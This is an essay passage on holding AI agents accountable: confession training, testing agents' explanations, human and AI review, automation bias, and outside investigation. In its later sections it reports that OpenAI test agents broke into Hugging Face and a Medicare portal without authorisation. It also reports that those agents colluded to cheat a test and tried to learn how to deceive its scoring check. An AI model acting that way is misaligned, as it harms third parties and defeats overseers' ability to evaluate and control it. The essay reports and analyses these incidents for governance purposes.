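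OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and a retailer might reasonably prefer Astra for that reason. But when Astra makes a serious mistake, its written reasoning may be less useful to investigators. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

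According to Fortune (2026), Astra's "looped" architecture can repeat some of its internal processing before producing text. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would follow OpenAI and go further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. They said the design had not necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

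### Training a model to confess

Another approach is to train the model to admit its failures honestly after it finishes the work. OpenAI researchers did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After each answer, the model wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. The researchers scored that report only for honesty, so an admission could not lower the score for the answer. Some workplaces likewise let staff report their own mistakes without punishment, because punishment would discourage reporting.

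In tests that tempted the model to misbehave, it broke a rule and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model broke no rule. A forum usually asks about a case because it already suspects a fault, so it needs to know the share of faults that the model admits. The model admitted about 90% of its faults if it broke a rule in 40% of cases, but only about 56% if it broke one in 10%, and it concealed or missed the rest.

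An agent also can't confess to a fault it doesn't recognise. The deciding agent could honestly report that it had followed every instruction, since nobody had told it to check the warehouse records. The clerk in the coat case was just as sincere when she said she had followed the sheet.

### Plausible, true or justified

Suppose the accountant asks the deciding agent why it paid for the coat. The agent replies that the summary confirmed a return and that the coat was the first item on the order. This answer is plausible because it fits the records and would explain the payment, but it is true only if those facts actually led to the decision. Even then, it doesn't justify the payment, because a careful clerk would have asked which item the customer had returned.

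A decision can also be justified when the explanation given for it is false. If the agent refuses a return because of the customer's surname, but the return was also six months late, the retailer can defend the refusal by pointing to the date. The retailer still has a serious problem, because the agent will also refuse on-time returns from customers with that surname.

What a forum needs depends on what it has to decide. To correct one payment, it needs the records and the right answer, but no explanation. To decide whether the payment was a fault, it must judge whether the facts available to the agent justified it, which the retailer can argue from the log. To prevent the next failure, or to apply a legal rule that depends on why the agent acted, it needs a true explanation. A merely plausible explanation can suggest where to look, but it is not enough for any of these purposes.

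Language models easily produce plausible explanations, which is a problem for people who want agents to account for their own actions. A rule cited in such an explanation may have had no influence on what the model did. In Cranefield and Oren's earthquake story, by contrast, explicit rules controlled the supply robot's choice and the operator could read them, so the robot could explain why it had not requested a mapping flight.

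### Testing a witness

An agent's account of what it did is more useful to an investigator if the agent can't alter the evidence. OpenClaw agents can edit their own instructions and memory files, so the files an investigator reads after a failure may differ from those in use at the time. The retailer should keep dated copies that the agents can't change. It should also question the version that made the decision, with the same inputs, because a newer version would only be guessing about what the earlier one did.

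The investigator can then test the explanation by changing one detail and rerunning the case a few dozen times, as the manager could with the policy sheet. If the agent says it chose the coat because the coat came first on the order, she can reverse the items. If it still usually pays for the coat, the explanation is probably false. Rerunning cases isn't a complete solution, though. When Chen and colleagues let their program repeat a task from the suspicious step, its accuracy at finding the error rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

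To find out how far to trust the agent's explanations in general, the retailer could create failures with known causes. In a test copy of its system, it could make the policy sheet misleading in 80 cases and mislabel a field in the order database in 20 others, then ask the agent to explain each wrong decision. An agent that always blamed the sheet would be right 80% of the time, but its explanations wouldn't help the retailer tell one cause from the other, because they would be the same in every case.

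Now suppose the agent correctly blames the sheet in 72 of the 80 cases and the database in 15 of the 20, and names the other cause whenever it is wrong. Its overall accuracy, 87%, is only slightly better, but it blames the database 23 times and is right in 15 of them. When it blames the database, the chance of a database fault therefore rises from 20% to 65%, which is a good reason to inspect the database first. Asking ten copies of the agent would add much less than asking ten independent witnesses, because the copies would tend to make the same mistake.

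The retailer would have to include in the test the kinds of fault it expects to investigate, and repeat the test after each update. It should also give the same cases to investigators who have only the logs. If investigators find the causes as often without the agent's explanations as with them, the forum can leave the agent out of the hearing.

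## Can the organisation that runs an agent review its work?

When an agent refuses a valid return, the retailer's own managers usually have the first chance to notice. The view that only people and organisations can answer for an agent depends on this internal review, because a company that can't check its agent's work can do little except pay for the damage. Judging the agent by an external standard also requires someone to apply that standard every day. If no reviewer can keep up with the agent, Nguyen and colleagues have a stronger case that some deployments leave nobody able to answer for the agent's actions.

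### Agents with employee numbers

Some companies have tried to manage agents like staff. Lattice sells software for managing staff performance. In July 2024, its chief executive announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment* (Franklin, 2024) that customers would be able to keep employee records for "digital workers", each with training, goals, performance metrics and a manager. Franklin dropped the plan three days later. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, hundreds of people had criticised it on social media, and one wrote that it "disrespects the humanity of your real employees".

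In HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout*, Franklin says the aim was to put a human directly in charge of each AI and make that person accountable for it. This is sensible, but a company can keep a list of agents and their owners without calling the agents employees. Lattice withdrew the feature before anyone could learn whether such reviews would catch mistakes.

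The New York bank BNY went ahead with a similar idea. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* reported in October 2025 that the bank's digital employees had logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews. Microsoft, which supplies the bank with cloud services and AI tools, has since said there are nearly 140. Each one is a group of agents that has an employee number and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

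One of BNY's AI agents repairs international payments with incomplete addresses. It uses a mapping service to work out, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, then submits the corrected payment for a person to review. BNY says checks that used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and that open investigations into payments have fallen by nearly 80%.

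The performance review consists largely of watching a live dashboard that shows how many transactions the digital employee has processed, how long they took, how many it missed, and how often human reviewers approved its work. The approval rate depends on the reviewers as much as on the agent. When reviewers kept sending back some of the payment agent's responses, its team decided that the responses were correct and the reviewers were clinging to old habits. The team responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining", though it is unclear from Microsoft's account whether the agent or the reviewers needed the coaching. The team may well have been right, but a team that had ignored a real warning could have given the same explanation. Someone would have had to compare the rejected responses with the right answers to know whether the reviewers were wrong.

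BNY is also developing scorecards and a formal "offboarding" process for agents that are replaced by a better version, which seems closer to a software upgrade than a dismissal. Neither Axios nor Microsoft gives an error rate, or an example of a digital employee that lost permissions after a bad review. The payment agent's best safeguard is probably its narrow job, since it can propose a correction but a person has to approve it.

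Experts disagree about whether agents need a new kind of management. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69% of a panel agreed that holding agents accountable requires new approaches, while 25% disagreed, warning that treating AI as exceptional could distract from the people in charge. BNY's methods lend some support to the minority view. Limited permissions, a second check and a dashboard are ordinary ways to supervise payments, and they don't depend on giving the agent an employee number.

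### What governments ask of deployers

Singapore's infocomm and media authority, IMDA, has published detailed guidance on supervising agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5. The framework is voluntary (K&L Gates, *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)*, 2026). It recommends dividing responsibility before an agent starts work. Senior leaders would decide what agents may be used for, product teams would test and monitor them, and users would follow the rules and report problems. For example, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. The owner of that use is accountable for whether it is appropriate, the AI team monitors changes to the model, and a subject specialist has to approve each draft.

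IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale, so it wants organisations to require human approval at selected points, such as before an agent makes a payment, permanently deletes data or does something unusual. The request should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the reviewer might have to write down a reason for approving. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files without permission by default but needs approval to change them, and it explains complicated commands in plain language before asking.

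The Australian Government has stricter rules for its own agencies. An addendum to its AI technical standard requires them to monitor each agent continuously, including for drift away from its goals, and recommends that they set up a "control tower" that shows which agents are running and whether they comply with regulations. The addendum also requires agencies to measure how often each agent completes its tasks successfully, but it sets no minimum rate.

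These two approaches are compatible because software can do most of the monitoring. But an alarm is much easier to write for an agent that tries to delete an audit log than for one that refuses a valid return. The refund agent would stay within its permissions and finish quickly, so a control tower might show nothing wrong.

Under British financial regulation, a bank must give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

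Regulators have used this power over ordinary software. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the system. Unlike a retail manager, who has no equivalent duty, a manager whose bank buys an agent could face a similar question and would need evidence that somebody had checked the agent's work.

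### A quarter each

Many companies don't seem to have decided who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees in the United States, according to its press release, Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). According to Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, the researchers asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for an agent's serious mistake. About a quarter each chose the employee using the agent, that employee's manager and the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

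Each of the three popular answers could be right for a different failure. An employee may have given a careless instruction, a manager may have let the agent send emails without review, or the risk team may have approved the agent without testing it. The survey also can't show whether people in the same company disagree, because the different answers could come from companies with clear but different rules. But Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, says that when he asks senior executives who is responsible, the most common reply is that they have never thought about it, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that relays a Bloomberg report.

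The software company Workato commissioned a survey of 1,001 information technology (IT) executives at large American organisations in May 2026. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that three in four expected IT leaders to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. Workato sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits from concern about them, but people can't review the work of an agent they don't know exists.

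Formally assigning responsibility for AI agents is easier than governing them. TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* reports an IBM survey in which 98% of executives said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37% believed its governance could scale with its use of agents. IBM sells AI services, and Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* cautions that the 3,221 respondents were describing their own organisations, with no independent check.

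### Three times the work, half as many new reviewers

Most companies still don't let AI agents act without human approval. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 48% of the managers in the Wharton study let AI do the work but require approval before it takes effect, and another 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts. The other 17% let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks. Human approval is therefore the main safeguard in most of these companies, and it depends on reviewers having time to read what they approve.

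*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been added to the company's code. Developers normally read one another's pull requests before merging them, so the study is a good test of what happens to an established review process when AI speeds up the work.

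The company reached its target after ten months. By then, around 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times the early 2025 figure, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

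Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how the amount of work changed.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
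| Did not review | 11 | about 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. An approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to read the code, since good code may need no comment, but the typical reviewer seems to have run out of time for careful reading.

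Quality does not seem to have suffered. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have been good enough to replace it. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Their measures cover a short period and could miss security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

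The study covers a single company with generous AI budgets. Still, its developers were experts who could read the work they were approving, and the company could have hired more reviewers. Reviewing is much harder for the retailer's employee, who has 2,400 refusals a day.

### Approving without checking

Reviewers with enough time may still trust the machine too much. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) demonstrated it with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid missed events that it did not flag, and did worse than students without an aid. They also followed its wrong advice when instruments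 they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

Professionals follow wrong automated suggestions too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

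These were experiments with advice, and neither involved an agent, but the refund reviewer is in a similar position because she sees the agent's decision before she makes her own. The retailer could hide the decision until she has recorded hers, but she would then be redoing the agent's work, which would take up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

IMDA recommends auditing the reviewers by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or very quick responses may indicate rubber-stamping. But a good agent also produces a low override rate. Suppose a reviewer checks 240 decisions a day, with two minutes for each. If the agent commits one fault in 10,000 decisions, a faulty decision will reach her about once every two months. Her override rate will look the same for weeks whether she reads every case or none.

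The retailer could solve this by planting faults. Each day, it would add two wrong decisions to her queue and block any she approved from taking effect. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. After 20 working days, she would have seen 40 planted faults. If she caught 36, the retailer would have decent evidence that she reads the cases. If she caught four, it would learn, before a customer complained, that her approval was worth very little. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, because someone who catches every refund for a million euros may still miss a fault like the one with the coat.

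A bad result would not necessarily be her fault. If twenty reviewers each caught only one in ten planted faults, the retailer should look at their workload before disciplining anyone.

### AI that reviews AI

Another system could review all 100,000 refund decisions. For each one, it would receive the customer's message, the order record and the agent's decision, and flag any decision that appeared wrong. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, and in He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers already covered more pull requests than people did.

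AI models can be good at reviewing work. In *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than the human contractors OpenAI paid to review the code, and evaluators preferred its criticisms of naturally occurring errors to criticisms written by humans 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. Newer models are probably better.

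False alarms matter a lot when faults are rare. Suppose the refund agent makes 10 faulty decisions a day, and the reviewing system catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of correct decisions. It would flag nine real faults and about 1,000 correct decisions. Five people could check all the flags at two minutes each, while checking every decision would take 400 people or more. However, more than 99% of the flags would be false, and people who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss them without looking.

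AI judges also disagree with one another, as Rhodes and Singer's three did when they graded the same answers. The retailer would therefore have to test the reviewing system with planted faults too, and repeat the test after each update, because the 90% may no longer hold.

The more serious problem is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose eight of the ten daily faults come from the policy sheet that says "30 days from purchase". A reviewing system that reads the same sheet will probably agree with the agent about all eight. Even if it catches 90% of the other two, it will miss about eight faults a day, although it missed only one in ten in tests. A second reviewing system with the same sheet would catch almost none of the faults that the first one missed.

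Using a model from a different company to review an agent's work helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

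A reviewer with different information would be more useful. The retailer could give the reviewing system the returns promise from the website and the delivery date from the courier's records, so that it might detect the contradiction. For the coat, a few lines of ordinary code to count the days since delivery would be better still, because they would not misread "purchase". Code like this can only check rules that somebody has thought of, so the retailer would still need people to read a random sample of unflagged decisions.

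### An owner who can stop the agent

The usual advice is to name a human owner for every important agent. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, says that an agent without a named owner should not be running. The owner must also have the authority to change or suspend the agent's work, because otherwise whoever reviews a failure would learn only whom to blame.

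A right to suspend the agent is of little use if the owner learns of a problem too late. Entrepreneur reports that Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, described two such cases to Bloomberg without naming the companies. At a large American retailer, an employee gave an AI system faulty instructions, and in less than six hours it wrongly told over 18,000 customers about refunds or cancelled orders. At an electronics company, a similar mistake put an 85% discount on a leading product for three hours, and more than 700 customers placed orders.

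The retailer could test its refund agent's owner with an unannounced drill. In a copy of the system that can't affect real customers, an engineer would change the policy sheet so that the agent started refusing valid returns. The retailer would then measure how long an alert took to reach the owner and how long she took to stop the agent. At more than 4,000 decisions an hour, the agent would make more than 1,000 during a 15-minute delay. The drill should also take place at night or while she is on holiday, because the agent works then too. She would pass only if she or a deputy could stop the agent without first finding an engineer who knew how, and the retailer had enough staff to handle refunds while it was off.

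A drill costs the company little, so it doesn't show whether she could stop the agent when stopping it would be expensive. The retailer's past decisions are better evidence, because they would show whether she had ever suspended the agent or reduced its permissions during a busy period, and whether anyone had overruled her. If she had asked for twenty clerks to handle the Portuguese requests and the manager who set the cost target had refused, that manager would have to answer for the faults that followed. If she needs his permission to suspend the agent, the retailer should record him as the agent's owner.

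## Who outside the organisation investigates and audits?

A retailer that reviews its own agent chooses which decisions to check and what to do about the results. If a manager overrules the agent's owner, customers may never find out. Outside review matters a great deal to those who hold organisations responsible, because an organisation has to account for its agent only if some forum demands it. It also matters to those who think that sometimes nobody can answer for an agent's failure, since an investigator may be able to trace an agent whose operator is unknown.

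Two incidents in 2026 show how this works in practice. In both, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other people's computers without anyone asking them to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company therefore had plenty of evidence of what the agent did.

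OpenAI describes the next few days in a technical report. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems led its staff to a cybersecurity test. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself.

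Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents doing much the same during a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the software store the agents used for their messages broke down, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

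### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

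The researchers had unusually good access, but OpenAI set its limits. They agreed to answer seven questions about the models and instructions involved, what the agents did and why, whether the agents collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. The researchers could not assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

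METR's researchers could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents they were investigating. It was an internal research model, and OpenAI had cut off its own staff's access to it after the incident. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI assistants based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These assistants often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a disguised, malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR cannot rule out that the assistants lied.

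OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text indicates. But it also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions. Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to the terms. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time.

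The objection is correct about the terms, but it is overstated if it means the report only repeats OpenAI's account. The two accounts differ on an important point, namely why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

### A check that did not exist

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of secret text as proof. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another in the software store. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

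Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text without doing the task. They mostly held back from using this method because they thought the scoring program would check their transcripts and disqualify them. They broke into another company largely to learn how to deceive that check, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched it on.

The agents' written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they believed it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, but here the agents' actions fit it well. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked.

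OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists this among their reasons but says the most common was to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference affects what needs fixing, because hiding the answers better would do little about an agent that already has the answer and is trying to fool the scoring program. Removing the impossible tasks would help in both cases.

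OpenAI has shut down the research model and removed the software store from the system the agents ran in. It is restricting network access and extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and tests. Staff are supposed to pause the work if the monitoring raises a serious alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood had no mandate to check that claim.

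It is hard to identify a forum here. METR and Redwood received a detailed account and asked questions, but could not judge the safeguards or order changes. Hugging Face, the victim, might have pursued its complaint, but its chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. OpenAI chose the remedies itself. In Bovens's terms, there was a great deal of information and some debate, but little judgment by outsiders.

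### Eighty-three days

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found one in Australia. An agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages.

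| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the public can use to report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
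| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in the government, 29 of them after its security team had recorded the incident. It reported finding no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The agency was the victim of the break-in, but its own response also needed explaining. It rated the incident as low in impact and took nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Its head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. These facts became public because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and the government tabled almost 100 pages on 23 November.

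On 6 October, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

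Early notices will contain mistakes. The companies involved in the Hugging Face case corrected their accounts several times. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this is fine if each correction is dated, so that readers can see who knew what and when. Changing an account without telling readers would be a failure.

The committee was a proper forum because it heard and challenged an account in public, and it belongs to a parliament that can change the law. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate, rapid review by officials. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese promised compulsory reporting and a regulator with "significant penalties", in a bill planned for 2027. However, the officials recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting,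 according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which adds that the government did not release the review's findings.

OpenAI has faced little beyond embarrassment. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the company is not expected to face consequences. The likely result is a worthwhile rule for the next company. But the forum could act only because OpenAI had reported itself, which it was not required to do at the time.

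### Access without power, and power without access

Several other arrangements could provide outside review before an incident, or give reviewers more authority after one. They differ in what reviewers can see, how much reviewers depend on the company, and what reviewers can do about a bad result.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | What OpenAI agreed to share | Unpaid, but needed OpenAI's invitation | Publicity |
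| Embedded evaluators | Continuous, on the company's terms | Need the company's continued consent | Publicity, if they may publish |
| Annual auditors | Records and staff, at intervals | Weaker if the company chooses and pays them | Depend on the law behind the audit |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and test models | Public authority | Fines, restrictions or recall |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can compel documents and testimony | Public authority | Orders, and fines in some cases |
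| UK Information Commissioner | Can compel information and inspect | Public authority | Fines and orders, over personal data only |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company for long periods. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators at OpenAI in May could have asked about the message board two months before the attack. However, people who share an office with the staff and need the company's permission to stay may become too polite. If METR felt some of that pressure after six days, evaluators who stay for a year will probably feel more.

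Auditors periodically check whether a company does what it is supposed to do. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits. An annual audit could easily miss a three-day attack. But an alert at OpenAI on 27 June did not reach anybody willing to stop an experiment, and an auditor could have tested for that problem.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Developers might then look for the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Financial auditing shows why this might be needed. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

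The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for external auditors, along with internal controls and a board committee. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers with false promises, so it might still pursue a company that ignored the accord, but that would be an indirect way to make a company hire an auditor.

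The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. The EU's AI Act lets it demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, order a company to restrict or recall one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission might have had trouble using its powers on that model, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

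An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike METR, the FTC doesn't need an invitation, because it can legally compel companies to hand over documents. But it usually keeps its investigations confidential, so other companies may learn nothing useful from one for years.

The UK Information Commissioner, one of the four regulators behind the joint statement on personal agents, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A case like the Medicare break-in might fall outside the Commissioner's remit if it involved no personal data. The refund agent would fall within it because it handles customers' names, orders and complaints. The Commissioner could ask the retailer why so many of the agent's wrong refusals went to people who write in Portuguese, which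 an evaluator inside an AI laboratory would have no reason to ask.

The reviewers who could best observe the agents had no power over the company. Authorities that do have power can't use it until they find out that something happened. Compulsory reporting would help with that, but a regulator would still need people who can read a thousand transcripts.

### Investigating without blaming

After a plane crash, an official body investigates the causes while courts and prosecutors deal separately with fault. Under international aviation rules, the investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel evidence but can't fine anyone. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it.

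The separation exists partly because people hide mistakes when an admission could ruin them. American law therefore keeps the board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots who accidentally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to a confidential scheme within ten days. Australia may adopt something similar for AI, since Head Topics expects companies that report promptly to get some protection from penalties.

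Looking for blame also makes investigators stop too early. An inquiry into fault could easily settle on the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June, because their decision is on record and a different one might have prevented the attack. They would then be in a moral crumple zone, much like the employee with 12 seconds per refund. An accident investigator would note their decision and go on to ask why so many agents shared one set of credentials, who had checked that the tasks were possible, and why news of the message board did not reach the people in charge of incidents. Each answer might lead to a separate fix, whether or not anyone had been careless.

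Separating a safety investigation from a criminal one does not give anyone immunity. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the NTSB's investigation publicly documented the company's role, but prosecutors could still charge the operator alone.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how the agents' motives arose from training. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them. An official body could go further by setting its own questions, publishing without the company's approval and ordering the company to preserve the model. Investigators could then give the preserved model the same task again with one detail changed, such as an assurance that nobody will read the transcript.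 The research model behind the Hugging Face attack still exists in OpenAI's storage, but METR's researchers could not try this.

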